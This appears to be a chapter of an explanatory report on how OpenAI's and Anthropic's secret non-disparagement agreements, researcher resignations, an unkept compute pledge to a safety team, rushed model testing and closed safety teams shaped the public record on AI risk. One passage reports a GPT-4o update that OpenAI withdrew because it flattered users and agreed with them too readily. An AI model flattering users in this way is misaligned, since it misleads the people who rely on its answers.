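The researcher in this example is invented and the numbers are simplified, but the valuation and the sale limits are real. Suppose the researcher left OpenAI in spring 2024 with vested units worth $4 million at the price of the latest tender offer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reports that this offer valued the company at $86 billion. In at least two tender offers, OpenAI had let former employees sell up to $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current staff, and it aimed to hold about one a year.

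| What the researcher does | Units on paper | Cash from the next two sales |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and keeps quiet | $4 million | $4 million |
| Refuses, and OpenAI cancels the units | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses, and OpenAI bars the researcher from sales | $4 million | $0 |
| Signs, then criticises OpenAI | $4 million, which OpenAI could cancel | Up to $4 million, less damages with no limit |

Even if the researcher thought there was only a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel the units, refusing would cost $400,000 on average. In return the researcher would keep a right to speak that he or she might never use. Someone with no complaint would sign without much thought, and someone with a moderate complaint would probably sign too. Only a person who was very alarmed, or unusually indifferent to money, would refuse.

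In June 2026, OpenAI was valued at almost ten times the 2024 figure. The same units would then have been worth nearly $40 million if the company had issued no new equity in between.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, believing he would lose his vested units. Piper reported that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum. OpenAI later said it had not cancelled anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, so by its account he never lost his.

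### Altman's apology and the signatures

After Piper's first article came out, an OpenAI spokesperson wrote to her that the company had "never canceled" anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources told her that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

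OpenAI's claim that it had never cancelled vested units may well be true, since nobody has produced a case of it doing so. Its claim that it would not cancel them contradicts the letters it had been sending to departing employees. This gap between the company's private and public positions is better documented than most, because both statements are in writing and concern the same units, and OpenAI was still pressing people to sign that spring.

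On 18 May Altman apologised on X. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that OpenAI had never clawed any back. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, which he said should never have been there, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

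Piper's second article made both accounts harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then OpenAI's head of personnel, had signed the termination letter. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the last page were his. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into those papers without his knowledge. OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused.

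Gizmodo reported that the papers "suggest Altman did know", but his signature alone can't show that. Chief executives sign long documents their lawyers drafted, and Altman may not have read the clauses. He had already conceded that he should have known. But these were the founding papers of the company that handled his employees' equity, so if he didn't read them, he was careless about something that mattered a great deal to his staff. Proving that he lied would take more evidence, such as an email in which a lawyer explained the clause to him, and the leaked papers that Vox described included nothing like that.

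Kwon's ignorance is harder to believe, because the key sentence in the letter he signed is short and in plain English. He may have let the personnel department put his signature on a template. But by his own account, his team had known about the problem for about a month before Piper's article, and OpenAI did not tell former staff that their equity was safe until after it appeared.

Altman and other executives took questions from staff on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Todor Markov, then a researcher at OpenAI, later described a meeting, probably this one, at which Altman denied having known about the clause. Vox published the signatures right afterwards, according to Futurism.

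Markov stated his conclusion in a court declaration in April 2025, when he and 11 other former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quoted him as saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, and that OpenAI's charter was a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. OpenAI did not comment directly on his claims about Altman, but said that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same.

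Markov was working for Anthropic by then, which gave him a reason to think badly of a competitor. But a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His declaration is useful evidence of what Altman told staff, but his conclusion about whether Altman was lying seems to be based on the same signatures that everyone else could see.

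The leadership lost some trust inside the company over the episode. In early June, an employee who had just resigned wrote in a company-wide Slack channel that he was "shocked and angered" by the clause and that, after hearing the leaders' explanations, his trust in them was "completely broken". He asked Altman how anyone could trust him to develop AGI responsibly when he had failed at the simpler task of not threatening his own departing staff. CNBC, which saw the message, did not name the employee.

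### How far OpenAI undid the agreements

CNBC reported that OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from the old ones, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" had been released from the clauses.

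The terms of release varied among the former employees who compared their emails in the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. OpenAI told some that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, and told others that it was releasing them from only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. One man who got the narrower wording realised that he still had a duty to hide the agreement's existence, so he told no one about the release until the personnel department gave him permission.

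Piper said in the same discussion that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely, because about half a dozen people she had spoken to before the change all later told her they were free, and many others confirmed it. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email but could get a release by asking for one. She made an exception for the mutual agreements, which she said covered Sutskever and probably the OpenAI veterans who lead Anthropic. If she is right, those people may not have been free in 2024 to say publicly what they thought of OpenAI's leadership.

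OpenAI kept its power to exclude people from share sales a little longer. It told CNBC in June that "all eligible current and former employees" had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. That assurance was limited, since OpenAI decided who was eligible and the same price did not guarantee the same sales limit. About two weeks later, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), the company set one sales limit for current and former staff, stopped excluding people who had joined competitors, and promised not to force buyouts at fair market value. Current staff kept priority if sellers offered more equity than investors wanted to buy.

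OpenAI appears to have kept to this. Fortune (2024) reported looser rules for a sale at the end of that year, and *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that current and former staff were planning to sell about $6 billion of shares together in August 2025. Markov's case is stronger evidence, because in April 2025 he still held his OpenAI equity even though he worked for a rival and had just called Altman a person of low integrity in a court filing. If OpenAI completes its planned public sale of shares, staff will eventually be able to sell on an exchange, and control over tender offers will matter much less.

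### The complaint to the SEC

The Washington Post (2024) reported in July that whistleblowers had filed a complaint against OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have led to penalties for staff who took concerns to federal regulators. This is more serious than a ban on public criticism because SEC rules forbid agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. In a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July, the whistleblowers asked the agency to enforce those rules swiftly and aggressively, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa, whose office shared the letter with the news agency, said that OpenAI's policies appeared to have "a chilling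 effect" on whistleblowers' right to speak up.

Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, asking him to answer three questions within two weeks. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had let them, and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time. On 19 and 29 July, his staff had already asked OpenAI for records. The second question makes sense only if employees needed OpenAI's permission to talk to the government, which was part of the worry.

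OpenAI had already promised in May to drop the non-disparagement clause, which met some of these objections. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty or finding over the complaint, though it can close an inquiry without ever disclosing it. The leaked papers are firm evidence that the clauses existed, but no regulator has publicly ruled on them, and the claim that OpenAI broke the law remains an allegation by anonymous people.

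### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement terms. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there, based on private information he could not share, that the company had asked at least one employee to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had "never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity". He wrote that Anthropic had used such terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, had come to see that this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing them since 1 June. He did not mention OpenAI, but 1 June was two weeks after Piper's first article, so the scandal at OpenAI may well have prompted the change.

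McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka replied that this looked like a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to mention them. In a second reply, McCandlish said Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements, and repeated that everyone could now talk about having signed one.

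Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, then settled most of the factual question by publishing his own agreement. It clearly required both sides to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. McCandlish may have been thinking of other agreements, but Habryka was right about this one.

Nanda's terms were much milder than OpenAI's in other respects. Anthropic gave him new money for signing, paid for an independent lawyer to advise him and accepted some of the changes he wanted. The clause bound Anthropic as well as him. It also let him report crimes and regulatory breaches to the authorities, a freedom that the SEC complainants said OpenAI's agreements put at risk. Anthropic gave him a release when he asked for one.

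But the secrecy had the same effect on outsiders trying to judge the company. They could not know that Nanda had taken money not to criticise Anthropic, so they could easily have read his silence as approval. Anthropic had presented itself as the more careful company, and its public reputation for safety formed partly while some of its former staff could not speak against it.

### The effect on the public record

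Before May 2024 OpenAI had strong means to stop former employees from criticising it and no comparable means to make them criticise it, so the public record must understate dissent. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that over 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements, of whom five had publicly reported being released from them when the post came out. The 500 figure is a guess based on lists of former staff. Several people named on the original list replied that they had never signed, and those who left while OpenAI was only a nonprofit had no equity to lose.

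The size of the error is much harder to judge, and former employees disagree about it. One who had moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said fear of losing money had never affected her decisions and she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She did feel unable to share her criticisms beyond a few trusted people, but she blamed this mainly on ordinary confidentiality agreements, the informal ways AI companies can make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and her wish to be a neutral expert. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, thought some signatories might have felt very constrained and others might never have noticed the clause.

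Hilton's case shows why a lifelong promise not to criticise a company matters even to people who have no criticism when they sign it. He left OpenAI on good terms with no intention of criticising it, and signed about a year before the scandal "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", according to The Decoder. In April 2025 he was one of 12 former employees whose court brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Under the original agreement, he would have risked his vested equity by joining the brief.

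Nanda, by contrast, wrote after Anthropic released him that he had nothing "too disparaging to say" and would seriously consider returning, though he worried that the company was pushing AI forward too fast and worsening a race. Two people are far too few to represent everyone who signed, and people who explain themselves on a public forum are probably more comfortable speaking than most. But their cases do show that a silent former employee could have been anyone from a person content with the company to a future opponent in court.

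The clause probably also skewed which critics the public heard. A moderately worried person had good reason to stay silent and keep the equity, while someone as worried as Kokotajlo might not, so the few who spoke before May 2024 may have been more alarmed than most critics. Readers who took those few as typical would have overestimated how strongly the average critic felt and underestimated how many critics there were.

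The whistleblowers still said little after OpenAI ended the non-disparagement clauses. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted in June 2024 that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in a newspaper interview was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that he and his fellow signatories of an open letter might have said so little because of agreements staff had signed as a condition of working at OpenAI. Kokotajlo had refused the exit agreement, so he was more likely restrained by ordinary confidentiality. Two years later, Campbell and McCauley confirmed under oath that a release in India had gone ahead before its safety review.

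A private contract does not normally excuse a witness from answering questions in court, so these agreements should have affected the testimony in *Musk v. Altman* much less than they affected interviews and blog posts. Sutskever, whose agreement with OpenAI was mutual according to Piper, said little in public about Altman for almost two years after the firing, then answered questions from Musk's lawyer for hours.

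## Statements by departing safety researchers

Dario Amodei and Sutskever both spoke warmly in public when they left OpenAI, but while working there both had written privately that they did not trust Altman. Among the departures, these two cases allow the closest comparison of private and public statements, because both statements come from the same person. Most of the other departing researchers who spoke did so only in public, so the useful question is which of their claims an outsider can check.

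### Amodei's notes

When Amodei left in December 2020, OpenAI (2020) wrote that he had "always shared our goal of responsible AI" and quoted his remarks from a staff meeting that month. He thanked Altman, said he was "really proud of the work we've done together" and added that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. Altman said he looked forward to years of collaboration. The company expected Amodei's new project to do more research and less product development, so a reader would have thought they were parting on friendly terms over a difference in emphasis.

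The New Yorker, which described Sutskever's memos in April 2026, also reported on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took during his years at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, Amodei wrote in them, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's reporters, who called the papers by Amodei, Sutskever and others "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

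The most important passage in Amodei's notes concerns the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer rival that was close to AGI and help it instead. Amodei had argued for the promise, and it was his main safety demand when OpenAI negotiated its 2019 investment from Microsoft. Tech Brew says he found out as the deal closed that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. OpenAI kept the charter on its website, which didn't mention that an investor might be able to block the promise. If the notes are right, OpenAI's public commitment differed greatly from its private agreement. The contract would settle the matter, but the public has only a summary of Amodei's notes.

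Amodei's public explanations for leaving gradually came closer to what he had written in his notes. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, a page of personal notes, reports that two people familiar with the split told the press it followed differences over direction after the Microsoft deal. In 2022 Amodei's sister Daniela, another Anthropic founder, said the group had wanted to make a "focused kind of research bet". In a November 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei denied that he had left because of Microsoft or commercialisation. He said there had been many questions about "exactly how we do the deal", and that safety should not be "just something we say because it helps with recruiting". He declined to discuss anyone else's vision, and said only that a person in his position might think the others were dishonest, and might be right or wrong.

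Dario Amodei spoke more bluntly about leaving OpenAI in 2025, saying that working for someone "whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person" does not work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*. He named no one in that sentence, but he had worked for Sam Altman. In June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026).

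Amodei took more than four years to say publicly what he had already written in his notes. His denial about Microsoft does not strictly contradict the notes, since he seems to have objected to one term of the deal and to how he learned of it. But anyone who relied on the denial would have underestimated how much the deal had damaged his trust.

He had ordinary reasons to be polite in 2020. He was leaving colleagues he liked and would soon need investors, and Piper believed that the OpenAI veterans at Anthropic were probably bound by mutual non-disparagement agreements. He now has reasons to criticize OpenAI, because Anthropic competes with it for customers and staff. The notes are therefore better evidence than the recent interviews, though he might have been building a case because he was thinking of leaving.

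### Sutskever's farewell

Sutskever announced his departure from OpenAI on 14 May 2024. In a post reproduced by Fortune (2024), he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and his successor, Jakub Pachocki. Altman called him "one of the greatest minds of our generation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI co-founder and Chief Scientist Ilya Sutskever is leaving the company*.

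Ilya Sutskever's public farewell to OpenAI expressed confidence in Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, which conflicted with what he had told the board privately. About seven months earlier, he had sent the outside directors one memo accusing Altman of consistent lying and another criticising Brockman. In 2023 he had also said that he did not want Altman to have a "finger on the button for AGI", according to Karen Hao's reporting in The Atlantic, as summarised by Fortune (2025).

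Sutskever may have changed his mind about Altman. He had backed Altman's return, and the board had since commissioned a review. But he did not say so under oath in 2025, when he described the dismissal as something he had thought right. He also had strong incentives to be gracious when he left. His vested shares were worth billions of dollars, OpenAI was still using its old exit agreements (Piper's first article appeared three days later), and within five weeks he had announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which would need investors. Fortune (2024) took his departure statement to suggest that he was leaving for a personal project and had no disagreement over safety, as most people would have.

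Ilya Sutskever's farewell message is firm evidence of a gap between his public and private views on trust. It also shows that such messages are weak evidence that a departing researcher was satisfied. After the firing, "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke in the AI world, implying that he had seen a frightening machine. The memos suggest that he was troubled by a colleague's behaviour.

### Leike and the public critics at OpenAI

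Jan Leike led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, and both resigned in the same week. On 17 May 2024 Leike wrote on X that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

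Leike had doubts about OpenAI's leadership before he resigned. According to Fast Company Middle East, his name was missing from the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return. Not signing took some courage, since nearly everyone else did. In reply to Leike's criticism, Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He did not dispute Leike's complaint about computing power. Less than two weeks later, Leike joined Anthropic.

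Some commentators overstated what Leike had said. Lawfare concluded that the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, and added that "Leike has said as much." He had said that OpenAI's priorities were wrong and that it was long overdue in getting serious about AGI. Those criticisms are severe, but they fall short of Lawfare's claim, because a company can take a danger seriously and still spend too little on it.

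Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Vox that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". In a newspaper interview that June, he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing safe systems and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Nobody could have disproved his estimate at the time, and he did not claim that OpenAI's leaders secretly shared it.

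William Saunders, another member of the Superalignment team, left in February 2024 and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September. He said OpenAI's new model, o1, was the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI had publicly reported the same finding a few days earlier and rated the risk "medium". Saunders also said the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour and might miss dangerous abilities in later models.

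His most concrete claim to the senators was that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. An audit from the time could prove or disprove this, but none is public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a colleague whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, separately said that he had warned the board in a memo about weak security. OpenAI said that his concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his claims. Two accounts are stronger evidence than one, but the men worked on the same team and may have been describing the same weaknesses.

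Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October 2024. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, that the world was not ready either, and that he did not think this was controversial among OpenAI's leaders. If he was right, executives privately agreed with an alarming assessment that they had not stated so plainly themselves. He distinguished this from whether the labs and the world were on track to be ready in time, which he left open. He said he was leaving mostly because he wanted to publish more freely and to be, and seem, less biased. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision.

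Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years of working on safety there. The following January he wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and that no lab had a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He blamed competition between labs more than any one company, since a lab that wanted to be careful could still lose to others that cut corners.

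In October 2025 Adler made a narrower complaint. Altman had announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health problems associated with ChatGPT and would relax some restrictions. Adler argued in The New York Times that the company should prove the problems had been mitigated. OpenAI had published estimates of how many users showed signs of crisis, but without earlier figures outsiders could not tell whether things had improved. This criticism is more useful than his general expression of terror because OpenAI could answer it by releasing numbers.

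### Sharma and Coxon at Anthropic

Researchers have also resigned publicly from companies other than OpenAI. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a farewell letter saying that "the world is in peril" from AI and several other crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no example, so the letter shows little beyond his unhappiness. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

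Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote in a post that "neither company is acting responsibly". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

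Of these statements, Coxon's most directly alleges a gap between private and public views of AI's danger. He wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it could "kill us all" before 2030, and that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear privately, as reported in The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. He named nobody and quoted no executive, so outsiders cannot compare private remarks with public ones.

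Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, immediately and publicly supported part of the statement, writing "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

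Hubinger agreed with Coxon less than it seemed, since his ten-year period runs to 2036 and Coxon's decade ends in 2030. His reply also weakens the charge of concealment, because he was a senior employee stating the fear openly under his own name. In 2025 Amodei had put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%, and Anthropic told its investors that a catastrophe was possible.

In the same thread, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which does not fit easily with his claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. That belief seems to be held mainly at Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months. He told WIRED that colleagues there used the terms "endgame" and "crunch time". Other employees could confirm or deny this, though people in software also use "crunch time" for ordinary deadlines.

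Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to win would eventually do. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. He left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had no shares that could gain value from a frightening story, which is a fair answer to anyone who calls his warning marketing. Mint noted that Anthropic had recently said it was moving to put safety ahead of speed wherever the two conflicted, and on Coxon's evidence it had not yet broken that commitment.

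### The pledge of 20% of computing power

Most of what these people said was judgement. Claims that no lab is ready for AGI, or that the risk is 10% or 70%, depend on predictions that reasonable people dispute. More has been documented about two of their factual claims, one on computing power and the other on the testing of GPT-4o.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years. This was an expensive promise because training large models takes enormous amounts of computing power, and it helped persuade outsiders that the company was serious.

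In May 2024, after Leike's complaint, Fortune reported that the team never came close to receiving its share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. The Decoder also concluded that the company had apparently not kept the promise. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was narrower than most people remember, which complicates the comparison. Lawfare described it as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, and Tech Brew as a fifth of its computing power. The original covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and its capacity was growing fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company had secured 100,000 chips by then. On the natural reading, the team would get 20,000 of them. If OpenAI had 300,000 chips by the next spring, those 20,000 would be just under 7% of the total,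 and a share of 1% to 2% would still fall far short of the promise. OpenAI would have needed at least a million chips for 20,000 to be as little as 2%.

On a more lenient reading, OpenAI promised a total amount of computing by 2027 and was free to supply very little of it in the first year, so nobody could have proved a breach before the four years were up. But a team with four years to solve a hard problem needs resources early, and OpenAI closed the team after ten months.

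OpenAI then described the promise differently. In the summer of 2024, after senators had asked about it, Altman wrote that the company was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement partly supports this wording, because OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute. But they were supposed to contribute to aligning superintelligence, while safety efforts across the company can include useful but different work, such as filtering abusive requests to ChatGPT.

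OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing either kind of work received. There is strong evidence that the team got less than the public understood it had been promised, which comes from the team's leader and from several people who spoke to two publications two years apart. The evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew in July 2023 that this would happen is weaker. The company may have made the promise sincerely and then decided not to keep it once ChatGPT's users needed the same chips.

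### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a faster model that could talk and interpret images, on 13 May 2024, the day before Sutskever left. In July, The Washington Post reported complaints from employees that the company had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

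A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran those tests, gave the Post a different account of the same week, saying that the team had finished its tests but that the schedule had been tight and OpenAI was rethinking how it did them. A spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process".

Under its Preparedness Framework, published as a draft in December 2023, OpenAI graded each model's risk in several areas from low to critical, and could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or below. In August 2024, three months after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published the model's grades, which were low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and barely medium for persuasion. By these grades, the release complied with the framework.

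In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their work, and that an analysis finished after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. This may be the same borderline result that OpenAI published as medium risk, in which case the employees and the company described one finding with different degrees of alarm. OpenAI maintained that the model was safe to release. The claim that testing was rushed is well supported, because a person who ran the tests conceded it, but no published document shows that OpenAI released a model it had graded as too dangerous.

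In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, that it had released the update anyway because other results were good, and that it had no specific test for flattery. More testing time would not have made up for the missing test, but it might have led someone to act on the testers' concerns. Readers can learn more about OpenAI's process from this voluntary admission than from any of the resignations.

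### The safety teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI closed the two long-term safety teams that Campbell described in court and has since closed a third, which it had set up to work on the company's mission.

| Team | Its work | Closed | What OpenAI did and said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling systems smarter than people | May 2024 | Said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research |
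| AGI Readiness | Preparing the company and the world for AGI | October 2024 | Moved members to other teams, as Brundage announced when he left |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting the company's mission | February 2026 | Called it routine reorganisation and made the team's leader "chief futurist", Platformer reported |

There is a reasonable case for integrating safety researchers into other teams, because a separate team can write papers that the people building the products never read. OpenAI also kept other groups for testing models and limiting misuse. Fast-growing companies reorganise often, so a count of closed safety teams can include reorganisations that don't reduce the company's safety effort.

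A separate team with a named leader and a promised budget can complain when the budget does not arrive. After OpenAI spread the researchers among other groups, nobody was in Leike's position to say that safety was short of computing power. Tech Brew reported that when The New Yorker asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One press officer's confusion proves little about the research, though three years earlier OpenAI had used the phrase "human extinction" to explain why it was setting up a team. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

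### Who leaves and who speaks

People who resign are bound to be unhappier than those who stay, and few of them criticize their employer publicly. About a dozen people have made nearly all the well-known statements, from companies that now employ thousands. The share of safety staff who left is a better measure. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that roughly 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. He thought the others had given up individually, not in a coordinated protest. The count was his own and depends on who he thought was working on AGI safety, but losing nearly half of a specialist group in a few months would be unusual at most companies.

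Not all of them left for Leike's reasons. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over the alignment work after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Three months after Leike's departure, he contradicted Leike's account, writing that lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". He may have received the resources that Leike was refused, or he may have been polite, as Sutskever was. His praise probably deserves slightly less suspicion than other farewell statements, since he could have said nothing on the subject.

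Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He said that Google had "acted very responsibly", though someone who heard only of his resignation could easily have mistaken it for a protest.

Rivalry also affects the evidence. Amodei and Sutskever founded competitors, and Leike and Schulman joined one. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI and left in November 2024, joined Murati's rival company. Others have built careers on AI risk. Kokotajlo runs a group that forecasts AI's future, and Brundage runs an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. They probably chose this work because they were worried, but their reputations would now suffer if the worry turned out to be exaggerated.

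The hardest comparison is with those who stayed, because employees seldom contradict their employer in public. Hubinger did so without resigning, and Brundage thought OpenAI's own leaders agreed with his bleakest sentence. Those who leave and those who stay may therefore differ less about the danger than about whether they can reduce it from inside. Hubinger and Coxon worked at the same company and agreed that it had no finished plan for controlling superintelligence. Coxon decided, "I can't be part of this anymore," and left, while Hubinger stayed to work on a plan.

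## The "Right to Warn" letter and later staff letters

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff speak about risk. Of its 13 signatories, eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda, who had moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, was the only named signatory working for one of the companies at the time. Hinton and two other prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

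### What the signatories argued

The signatories wrote that AI companies had themselves acknowledged risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction. Their complaint was that the companies knew things outsiders didn't about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely each kind of harm was. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not expect special company structures, such as OpenAI's nonprofit board, to change that.

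Employees were in a position to warn the public, but they had signed broad confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

The letter discloses no secret finding, such as a hidden test result, a concealed accident or an executive's private estimate of the odds of disaster, so it can't show that any company's private beliefs differed from its public statements. The signatories claimed only that the two could differ and that outsiders couldn't measure the difference, because the people who knew what the companies privately believed had promised not to tell. That is a good argument for changing the rules, but it isn't evidence that a particular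 company was hiding something, since a company with nothing to hide would have looked the same from outside.

Some readers attributed more to the letter than it contains. A month later, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman that the signatories had announced they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The signatories' letter doesn't contain that phrase and mentions OpenAI only beside their names. The phrase matches Kokotajlo's explanation for resigning.

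### The four demands and the case for confidentiality

The signatories asked every advanced AI company to commit itself to four things:

1. It would not use contracts to forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization.
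3. It would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risk after other processes had failed.

OpenAI replied with the statement it also gave about Kokotajlo's forecast. It neither accepted nor rejected any of the demands, but pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. Google did not immediately respond, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Hilton credited OpenAI with dropping its non-disparagement clauses, but wrote that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

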